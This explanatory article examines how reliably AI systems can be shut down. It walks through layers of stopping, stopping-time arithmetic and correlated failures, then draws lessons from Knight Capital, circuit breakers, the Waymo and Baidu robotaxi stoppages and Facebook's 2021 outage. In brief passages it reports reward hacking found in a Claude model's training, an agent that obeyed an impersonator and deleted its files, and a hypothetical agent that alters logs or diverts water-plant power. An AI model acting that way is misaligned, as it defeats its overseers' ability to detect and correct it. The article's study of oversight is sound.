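# How far off switches can be relied on to stop AI systems in a crisis

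## What shutting down an AI system involves

An off switch, or kill switch, is any technical or organisational means for people to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system from running. The idea comes from factory machines such as presses and conveyors, which have buttons that halt them when something goes wrong. Now that AI systems can run code, move money and send messages with little supervision, governments want an equivalent for them. The Indian Express (2026) reported in September that California's governor had directed a panel of experts to consider a kill switch for advanced AI, and that a bill before the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require the leading developers to set up a way to shut their systems down quickly.

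People are usually confident that they can stop an AI system because it is software on a computer, and anyone can turn a computer off. This is right for many systems. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that disconnecting a model on known infrastructure is a practical and effective safeguard. But they point out that this argument assumes people will find the dangerous activity in time, can trace it to components within their reach, and can interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. Any of these assumptions can fail even when the system does not resist. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without working against the people responsible, and even a perfectly corrigible system may be hard to stop.

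### What there is to switch off

A hypothetical company pays its suppliers through an AI agent, a model connected to software that lets it take actions over many steps. The agent reads invoices, checks them against orders, schedules payments and writes to suppliers when the figures do not match. If it starts paying invoices for goods that nobody ordered, the finance director will want to shut it down, but she first has to decide what exactly to turn off.

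An engineer can end an AI agent's running process, the program executing on the company's server, in seconds. But the agent may already have queued payments at the bank, set a timer to restart the program at six, or passed a task to another agent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, examine the signals that an operator would naturally take as proof that an agent has stopped, and find each insufficient. A process exit proves only that one process has ended, and an acknowledged cancellation proves only that some endpoint accepted the request or tried to act on it. In their central example, an operator receives the acknowledgement, revokes the agent's credential and watches the local process exit, but a remote worker still completes the job because a queue had already accepted the message.

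People can also stop an AI system through the software around the model. A language model only produces text, so when it asks to pay an invoice, a conventional program that holds the bank login makes the payment. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technologies, regards this program as a point where people can impose a halt whatever the model writes, by closing an account or cutting a connection. They have to cut the right connection, because a program that loses one tool may retry or find another route. The software's built-in stop functions are also weaker than their names suggest. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions in six widely used frameworks for building agents and found that they did not fully hold back the agent's actions in any of the six.

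A developer or cloud provider, not the company, probably runs the model, performing inference (running the trained model to produce outputs) for many customers at once. If the provider stops the model from answering, the payment agent can't plan anything new, but its program keeps running and the instructions it has already issued still go through. Every other customer also loses the model. If the company shuts down its own server instead, other customers keep the model, including any whose agents have the same fault.

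Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let the program into the bank, the mail system and the order book. Revoking them is attractive because it needs no cooperation from the agent. Zhu and Wang's *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a scheme in which withdrawing one authority invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents, the helpers that an agent sets to work. Without such a scheme, somebody has to find each sub-agent separately. Even with one, a bank that has accepted a payment order may not check the key again before paying. A sub-agent that also works for another department, on separate authority, should be able to continue that work when the payment agent misbehaves, and much of the paper deals with how to revoke one authority while keeping the other.

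None of these measures affects the model weights, the file of learned numbers that is the model, and anyone with a copy of that file can run it. Developers keep copies, along with checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. They have good reason to keep them after an incident, since investigators will want to study the model that caused it. A developer that deleted all its copies could not restart the model, but any outsiders with copies could still run it.

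At the lowest level, shutting down an AI system means turning off the machines it runs on or cutting their power. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes this as relatively straightforward, technically, for systems that run only inside data centres. However, large AI services run across many data centres, and The Indian Express notes that these have backup systems to save workloads when something fails. Cutting the power also stops whatever else shares the equipment, and Perez warns that it may corrupt the logs of what happened.

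The layers rarely have a single owner. In Perez's account, the provider usually controls the model, the customer controls the connections to tools, the cloud operator may control the server, and a utility or data centre controls the power. Perez calls effects that have already occurred "the blind spot of stop" because interrupting the system at any layer cannot take back a message or reverse a payment or completed order.

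### From the first sign to a confirmed stop

Before any of these measures can work, someone has to notice the trouble, and someone with authority has to decide to act. Either step can fail. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone may press. He died ten days later. Trained people hesitate as well. Airline pilots on an unstable approach are supposed to climb away and try again, but they do so in only about 3% of cases.

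Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. This suggests that often nobody stops an AI system once harm is under way. The figure is poor evidence of how often stopping works when somebody tries it, because a database of harms will have few entries for stops that came early enough to prevent any harm.

When an agent belongs to one firm and its model to another, it can be unclear who has the authority to shut it down. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether that decision falls to the vendor or the customer's head of technology. In an emergency, the two parties can lose an hour if each thinks the decision belongs to the other. One remedy is to make stopping the default. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI now requires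 its responders to pause suspicious agent activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The opposite error is to let anybody give the order. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's.

After someone carries out the stop, someone has to check whether it worked. Zhu and Wang allow three answers: the activity has stopped, it has not stopped, or nobody can tell. The third is the most valuable because an operator who hears nothing from a remote service for ten minutes will be tempted to count the silence as success.

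The system must then stay stopped. A timer may restart it, or someone in another office may start it again on a different server. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes how Nvidia's OpenShell, a runtime for agents, deals with part of this problem by issuing new credentials at each restart, so that the old ones no longer work. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a plan for cases in which operators cannot promptly bring a system back within its intended limits, would allow such a system to be contained rather than destroyed, provided that it can no longer operate freely.

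Finally, the people who relied on the system have to manage without it. If the invented company let its accounts clerks go two years ago, its suppliers now go unpaid. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system, yet find it harder and harder to order a stop because it has no workable alternative. Although this stage comes last, it affects the decision from the beginning.

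### Stopping time

Stopping time is the time from the first sign of trouble to a confirmed stop. For a stop to succeed,

detection + decision + execution + verification < time until the harm is irreversible,

with both sides counted from the same moment. Engineers of chemical plants have worked with a condition like this for decades. They call the right-hand side the process safety time, which EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a definition from a British association of industrial equipment users, gives as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does nothing.

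Suppose the first false payment appears in the invented company's ledger at 9:00. A clerk notices at 9:20, the finance director gives the order to stop at 9:50, and an engineer ends the program at 9:55. At 10:30 the bank confirms that it has cancelled everything in its queue, so the stopping time is ninety minutes. If the bank settles payments at noon, the company has lost very little, but if it settles them at 10:00, the queued money is gone even though the program ended five minutes earlier. The stopping time includes verification because until someone has checked, nobody knows whether anything else still needs to be stopped.

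The example also shows that people can meet the condition either by stopping the system faster or by delaying the point at which harm becomes irreversible. Perez recommends delay for actions with serious consequences, by holding transfers before settlement and keeping deleted files recoverable for a while. When an agent sells a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, such a delay may be the only way to leave time for a human decision.

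Some margin is necessary in either case. In a note, Britain's Institute of Measurement and Control (InstMC) cites a rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should respond within half the process safety time, but questions the basis for that figure. The institute counts time from when the safety system trips, because it may be impossible to determine when the trouble began. Similarly, an AI agent may drift from its task for a week before showing any sign of it, and can therefore do a great deal of damage even if it is stopped soon after the first sign.

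A shutdown can fail fairly often even when each stage looks dependable by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that noticing the problem, deciding to shut the system down, carrying out the shutdown, verifying it and keeping the system stopped each succeed 95% of the time. If the stages are independent, all five succeed with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so nearly one attempt in four fails.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that safeguards fail independently. The network failure that sets off a crisis can also disable the monitoring, the telephones and the console an engineer would use to end the process. An agent with administrator rights could alter the logs that people use to notice trouble and to confirm that the system has stopped. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards which look separate may fail together when they rely on the same communications, institutions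 or sources of information.

Suppose nine in ten emergencies are routine and each shutdown stage succeeds in 99% of them, while the tenth is a crisis in which each stage has only a 59% chance of success. Each stage's average success rate is still 95%. If the stages are independent within each kind of emergency, the full sequence succeeds in about 86% of all emergencies, up from 77%, because the failures are concentrated in the same few events. In crises, however, it succeeds only about 7% of the time. Multiplying the average success rates therefore gives a figure that is too low for emergencies overall and far too high for crises, when people most want an off switch. A company that measures its 95% in drills under calm conditions will not detect this difference.

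A backup stop channel is less useful if it can fail for the same reason as the first. If two channels each fail one time in 20 and their failures are independent, both will fail together one time in 400. If every failure comes from a login system they share, both will fail together one time in 20, so the second channel adds no protection.

### Shutdown, pause and safe state

A shutdown ends a system's operation until people decide to restart it, while a pause is a temporary stop after which people expect the same system to resume. An engineer may type the same command in both cases, but a pause normally leaves the agent's memory, credentials and task queue in place, so lifting it too early brings back the original problem.

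Several other measures fall short of either. Throttling slows a system by limiting how many requests it handles, but the system keeps working. Revoking access can mean barring the agent from a service or barring a customer from the model; either way, the model keeps running for others. A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one, which keeps a service going but helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. Perez reports that Anthropic rolled back the training of its model Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

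Providers of hosted models use these measures in stages, from narrow to broad. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists limiting the rate of use, suspending one customer, retiring one version of a model and, under catastrophic conditions, terminating the platform. Axios describes a Salesforce product with a similar range, from a single request to a company's entire account. The narrow measures are less disruptive, so operators can take them on weaker evidence, but someone has to know which customer or agent is causing the trouble.

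A safe state is a condition in which a stopped system, and whatever depends on it, causes no further harm. Stopping a system does not guarantee that it reaches one. In a chemical plant, the running process controls heat and pressure, and an abrupt halt can cause the release operators want to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a fixed order. For this reason, standards for machinery distinguish an immediate cut of power from a controlled stop that removes power afterwards. Abruptly stopping software can also cause harm. If the engineer ends the payment agent after it has changed the bank details in half of the supplier records, the clerks who take over by hand will pay the wrong accounts. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk systems to a halt "in a safe state", but as Perez notes, it does not define the term or explain how a system reaches that state.

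People who ask whether an AI system has an off switch may be asking whether anyone can stop it at a layer they control, whether they will stop it in time, given how fast the harm is moving and how slowly organisations decide, or whether they should stop it, given what the stop itself would do. The answers can differ for the same system. The riders in the station could and should have stopped the escalator, but they did not do so in time. Perez imagines a harder case, in which a misaligned agent controls a country's energy supply and diverts power from the desalination plants that provide most of the country's drinking water. Halting the agent would leave the plants down for days, with no other supply to fall back on.

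## Knight Capital, 2012: stopping automated trading

Brokers and stock exchanges had to stop runaway software long before anyone built AI agents, and they kept detailed records. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program began trading at Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The program was ordinary code with no means of resisting shutdown, and Knight's engineers had access to the servers it ran on. They still needed about 45 minutes to stop it, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

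### How the fault arose

The program was a router called SMARS. It split each customer's order, known as the parent, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, originally used a counter to stop sending child orders when the parent was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

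In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody did. When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and kept sending child orders.

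The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. (The SEC's 2013 press release says Knight sent 4 million orders, but the SEC's order against Knight gives this as the number of trades.) Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it had sold without owning.

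A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes is about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. This is only an average, because the final loss depended on the prices Knight could get for the shares.

### The failed stop

The first sign of trouble came at 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, when one of Knight's internal systems began sending staff automated emails. The 97 emails named the router and described an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to find the fault. Knight took about two and a quarter hours from the first email to stop the faulty trading, which began only after two thirds of that time had passed.

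When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large volume of shares building up in an internal account. But the account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these shares came from. Their monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades had happened, gave no automatic warnings and did not display the limits, which the person watching had to remember. It also lagged when trading was heavy.

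The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Knight's unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion, at an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million could have stopped the trading almost at once. Elsewhere at Knight, one trading group already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded a limit on profit and loss.

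Knight had no automatic block, so someone had to decide to disconnect the router, and there was no procedure for doing so. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. Disconnecting it would have interrupted service to customers, which may have made staff reluctant, although the SEC did not estimate the scale of that disruption.

In one attempt at a repair, the engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The SEC did not record their reasoning, but when a fault appears on the first day of a release, engineers naturally suspect the new software, and they commonly go back to the previous version. The previous version contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so those seven servers started Power Peg as well.

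A repair depends on a correct diagnosis, and acting on a wrong diagnosis can spread the fault. The staff could have cut the router off from the market knowing only that its orders were wrong, then looked for the cause without losing money every second.

This is much easier to see afterwards. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a blog post on the case, quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who argues that listing what people failed to do does not explain why they acted as they did. Knight's engineers did not know that one server lacked the update and could not know how large the loss would become. Operators therefore have good reason to decide in advance when a system should be disconnected.

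The SEC did not record who stopped the orders or how. Stopping them did not make Knight safe, because the firm still held billions of dollars of shares that it had never meant to trade. The losses pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). A group of investors rescued it, and it later merged with a competitor, Getco, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10%, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

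### Limits before the trade

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of accident, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders which look erroneous or would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. According to a law firm's summary on JD Supra, the controls must work automatically and before the trade. Because many brokers let customers trade directly through the broker's connection to an exchange, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) puts the controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so that customers cannot simply switch them off.

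Knight was violating this rule on the day of the accident. Most of its controls checked orders before they reached the router, when the 212 customer orders still looked normal. The router then produced the faulty orders. Knight had no adequate check on the orders leaving the router, such as comparing them with the orders that had entered it.

Knight's own reviews also missed the gap. Its compliance staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 a different system traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, and Knight fixed only that system. Five months later its chief executive signed the yearly certificate, believing that the firm complied with the rule. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, a little more than the firm lost in an average minute that morning, in its first case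 under the rule.

In trading, a kill switch is usually a command that blocks all of a firm's orders at once. The provisions that the SEC applied to Knight do not mention one, although a capital limit that blocks all further orders has much the same effect. A preset limit acts automatically, whereas someone has to give the kill switch command. In its guidance, *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, asks highly automated firms what controls they use, "such as kill switches".

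### Halting a whole market

Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 22.6%, and the following year US exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which trigger a halt when prices fall by a fixed amount. The halt is meant to give investors time to gather information before sellers run out of buyers.

Under current rules, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% halts it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The two shorter halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m. Falls of 7% halted trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The exchanges studied these halts with advisers from large trading firms in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

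Nobody had to decide whether to halt trading, because the exchanges had set the trigger levels in advance. A central data system compared the index with the previous close every second. When the fall reached 7%, the system sent a message, and the exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities. The process was slower at CME, a futures exchange in Chicago that did not receive this data feed. Its staff heard about each halt on a conference call and stopped trading manually about a minute later, by which time some 4,400 contracts had traded. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades reported after the halts had begun.

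China's experience was very different. Its regulator introduced a circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. The breaker halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved by 7%. The market reached both levels twice in the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the rule from 8 January.

| | US, October 1997 | China, January 2016 | US, March 2020 |
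|---|---|---|---|
| First halt | 4.5% fall, 30 minutes | 5% move, 15 minutes | 7% fall, 15 minutes |
| Next level | about 7%, closed for the day | 7%, closed for the day | 13%, another 15 minutes |
| From reopening to next level | 24 minutes | about 6 minutes on 4 January, about 1 minute on 7 January | not reached |

The United States had made a similar mistake in 1997, when its thresholds for halting trading were also low and close together. The Working Group recalls a consensus at the time that this may have added to the selling after the first halt. In China, investors who could trade again after the 5% halt knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day.

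Investors had another reason to sell besides the breaker. A ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and some analysts expected these shareholders to sell more than 1 trillion yuan of shares, according to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017). In a statement quoted in Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016), the regulator denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but conceded that it had done more harm than good.

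### Whether a known threshold speeds up selling

Economists call the suspected problem the magnet effect. An investor who plans to sell some shares today and some tomorrow has no reason to hurry if the market will stay open. If a halt is near, she may sell them all now in case she can't sell later. When many investors do this, the price falls faster and the halt becomes more likely. Potential buyers also want a lower price, since a halt could leave them unable to sell the shares while bad news arrives.

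Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive this effect from a mathematical model and compare it with American market data. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the data were trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market came closer to a halt, prices swung more widely, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. These findings fit the model, but falling markets tend to be volatile anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of this the threshold caused.

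The Chinese episode allows a better comparison because the rule came and went so quickly. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, studied index futures during the four days of the breaker and just before it, a period that included a move large enough to have caused a halt. Sudden price jumps became more likely as the index neared the threshold when the breaker was in force, but distance from the threshold had no significant effect without it. They found no effect on the general direction of prices or on ordinary volatility. Their evidence is also limited because the breaker lasted only four days. Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, also found a magnet effect in the Chinese halts.

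The main evidence against a magnet effect comes from the March 2020 halts. The Working Group found no sign of the effect at the 7% or 13% thresholds. On all four days the index fell further after trading resumed but never reached 13%, and the group concluded that prices had settled at levels unrelated to the thresholds. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back just before the halts. Both groups represent exchanges, which have an interest in defending their own rules. The halts are also limited evidence because three of the four came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, which left hardly any time for a rush to build up.

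The evidence suggests that a known threshold does the most damage when it is close to normal price movements and crossing it causes a long halt. Chen recommends wider limits in volatile markets and triggers based on more direct signs of disorder. He also suspects that the American market would have been fine without the halts of March 2020. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a trigger based on volatility instead of price, which weakens the magnet effect in its model.

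### What carries over to AI systems

The case for automatic triggers also applies to any AI system that can do harm faster than people can decide whether to stop it. OpenAI's responders have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $307 million in that time. AI laboratories have since begun to automate some shutdowns.

Limits set in advance can also apply to AI agents, at least for things a program can count. A company can cap how much its payment agent spends in an hour or how many suppliers' bank details it changes, and enforce the cap with software the agent cannot alter. Knight's experience suggests checking what the agent is about to do, not just the instructions it received. A bank or cloud provider can also cut off a customer's agent, much as a broker can block a customer's orders, even while the customer is still looking for the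 fault.

The magnet effect may carry over to AI in a milder form. If a provider suspends customers above a known level of use, those near it have a reason to rush their remaining work through.

Other advantages of the stock market are harder to reproduce. American shares trade on many exchanges, but these have agreed to follow one index and one signal, and even then CME was a minute late. AI providers have no comparable signal that would halt every copy of a model at once, and no index measures the harm an AI agent is doing. An agent that leaks a trade secret may send only one email, which no limit on volume would catch.

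Exchanges can also cancel some trades after a halt, but nobody can undo an AI agent's leak of a secret to a competitor. Finally, the SEC had the power to investigate Knight and enough records to establish that the first warning came at 8:01. After an accident with an AI agent, investigators may have only the logs that the companies involved chose to keep.

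## The San Francisco blackout, 2025: when stopping is not safe

Knight Capital could have cut its router off from the market before anyone understood the fault, though this would have interrupted some service. A driverless car is harder to stop safely because a stationary car still takes up space on the road. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, as Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went dark, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions across the city. The cars' software stopped them as a precaution, without an order from anyone, and some of them blocked fire engines, buses and an ambulance.

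### How a cautious default blocked the streets

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and then takes a turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also request a "confirmation check" from a person at a remote centre before it crosses, and that it waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks when its fleet was small. They are sensible for a single car, since a short wait is much less dangerous than wrongly deciding to cross.

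During the December blackout, many Waymo cars asked remote operators for checks at the same time, which few had needed to do in smaller outages. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo has 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43.

A queue like this can grow long even if demand exceeds capacity only slightly. Suppose ten operators each need 30 seconds per request, so that together they answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 25 a minute the queue grows by five cars every minute, and if requests keep coming at that rate for an hour, 300 cars are waiting and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. (These numbers are invented, as Waymo has not published its own.)

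In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, which oversees these taxis, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes each, or at least 53 hours in total. Some later accounts wrongly reported these stops as more than 1,500 stranded cars. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's crews and tow trucks had to fetch 62 cars.

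These figures don't show how much of the trouble the dark signals caused, because Waymo's count includes stops for ordinary congestion. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. Waymo declined to tell the city how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

Stopping is safe for a single car only if other drivers can get around it. Three or four cars waiting at the same junction can block it, and the traffic behind them then delays the tow trucks.

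### Six hours to clear the cars

The utility says the outage began at 1:09 p.m., according to Smart Cities Dive. The city described what followed in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 and found a Waymo blocking traffic. They had to move it so that more engines could get in. Emergency dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline for police and fire crews at about three o'clock and had made 31 calls by eight. They spent most of that time on hold, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

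Waymo says that its cars had no notable problems in the first hours and that requests for confirmation rose sharply only at about 5 p.m. At 4 p.m. it told the San Francisco Chronicle that its cars were still serving the city, according to the newspaper's report, republished by Mass Transit (2026). Mission Local (2025) reported that the company suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and announced this shortly after 7.

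The worst recorded cases occurred in the hour before the suspension. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 encountered a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late; SFMTA did not record how the delay affected the patient. At 5:32 the city sent firefighters to a burning building and messaged driverless-car companies to avoid the area. A Waymo blocked one of the fire engines anyway, and 21 minutes after the message a dispatcher was still on hold trying to get the car moved.

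Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive about this car at 5:46, nine minutes before the suspension. He later said he had also phoned her and asked her to take the cars off the road immediately. The company made the decision to suspend, and the messages do not show whether the mayor prompted it.

Suspending rides did not clear the streets. The city received most of its reports between six and eight. At 8:24 the co-chief executive wrote to Lurie that every car had pulled over or was returning to base. Waymo's cars returned to service on Sunday afternoon, except where the power was still off. Most customers had power again by midday on Sunday, but some went without it for up to three days.

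By Waymo's account, the decision took 55 minutes. The stopping time was about six hours, counted from the first blocked fire engine to the message at 8:24. More than half of that time passed before the company gave the order. Firefighters and dispatchers knew before then that some cars were in the way, but their only way to tell Waymo was a hotline that kept them waiting.

The city logged 42 incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA acknowledges that it cannot use its records to separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout itself, which raised emergency calls by about 40%. It also thinks staff missed many incidents because they were busy.

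### What Waymo changed

Waymo has added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can now mark a district as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. The company told the city that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for ranking urgent problems. It did not say how many people it had hired for surges, and it would not commit to feeding the city's messages about emergency scenes directly into its software.

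With fewer confirmations, the software decides alone more often. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks this would have prevented the jams, and the 7,000 successful crossings support his view. But human checks exist for cases where the software is unsure, and if it misjudges a kind of junction, every car in the fleet can make the same mistake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued instead, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators need rules for how companies use remote assistance.

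The hotline had already failed during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls and spent 38 minutes on the line. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. State law gives companies until July 2026 to let emergency crews reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The city also wants companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to test them in joint exercises.

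### Later stoppages

More than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes passengers who were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. One car's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Some passengers reportedly waited nearly two hours (The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). Police reported no injuries.

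The police blamed a system failure without explaining it. In Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication breakdown was the more likely cause. A later column, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the cars lost their link to Baidu's servers and stopped where they were, as programmed, but it cites no official source, so this explanation remains conjecture.

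After Baidu's cars stopped, regulators suspended its service in Wuhan and halted new permits for the whole industry. *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, in The Straits Times, attributed this to unnamed sources. In July most of the Wuhan cars were still parked under covers. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that China was authorising robotaxis again by late that month. A draft national standard would require cars to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance with their on-board systems.

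Waymo had smaller stoppages in San Francisco. About a dozen cars got stuck in the crowds after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that some stood so long that their batteries ran out. On 18 November the company paused its service at about 11 a.m. after cars blocked flooded junctions, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

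### Facebook locked out of its own network

In San Francisco the remote centre was slow but still working. According to Waymo's filing, the number of requests caused the delays. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) had suspected that the blackout also cut the phone network between the cars and the centre. A comment published by Stanford CIS, a law research centre, only speculates that the connection was lost, but notes that without any wireless link the cars could not have received help at all.

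Facebook's engineers were in a similar position on 4 October 2021, when Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, explained the cause in *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021). During routine maintenance, an engineer's command accidentally disconnected the network between the company's data centres. A bug kept a checking tool from blocking the command.

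A precaution then made things worse, much as in San Francisco. Facebook's address servers tell other computers where to find its services. If the servers at one site lose contact with the data centres, they withdraw from the internet so that traffic goes to a healthier site. That day the servers at every site lost contact, so they all withdrew.

The engineers normally made repairs over the network that had just failed, and their separate emergency connection was down too. Many of their internal tools also needed the address servers. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict security made it slow to get in and change the equipment. The New York Times reported that some employees could not enter company buildings because their badges had stopped working.

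Operators must therefore be able to stop or restart a system without relying on that system or on anything likely to fail with it. Waymo's own facilities, for example, also lost power during the blackout, so the company began returning some cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. A company with an AI agent can check this by asking whether its engineers could still log in, reach one another and cut the agent's connections if the agent, its model and their cloud service all failed at once.

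Independence carries a security risk, because each extra way into a system is also a way in for attackers. Janardhan defended Facebook's strict security for this reason, saying that better daily protection was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

### Working without the system

A stop is easier to order when people can continue the work some other way. Hospitals, power grids and payment systems have lost ordinary computer systems often enough to show what a fallback needs, though there is little evidence yet from large AI failures in these industries.

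Attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015 by taking over the grid's control computers. The utilities restored power within hours because crews could drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand. Crews could not have restored the grid this way if it had needed software to balance it from second to second.

Manual procedures also need people who still have the skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they started using AI. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital that switches off such a tool may for a while do worse than it did before buying it.

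Keeping an older version or a duplicate system ready helps only if it takes over when needed. In June 2018, about 5.2 million Visa card payments failed in Europe. Visa told a British parliamentary committee that a component in its main data centre had failed only partly, which kept the backup from taking over. Rehearsals can reveal such gaps, but only for failures that people think of. Facebook regularly practised losing a data centre, which helped it restore services gradually without overloading its power supply, but it had never practised losing the whole network. A fallback should also cover stops that the user did not choose, as when a government order cut customers off from two of Anthropic's Claude models in 2026.

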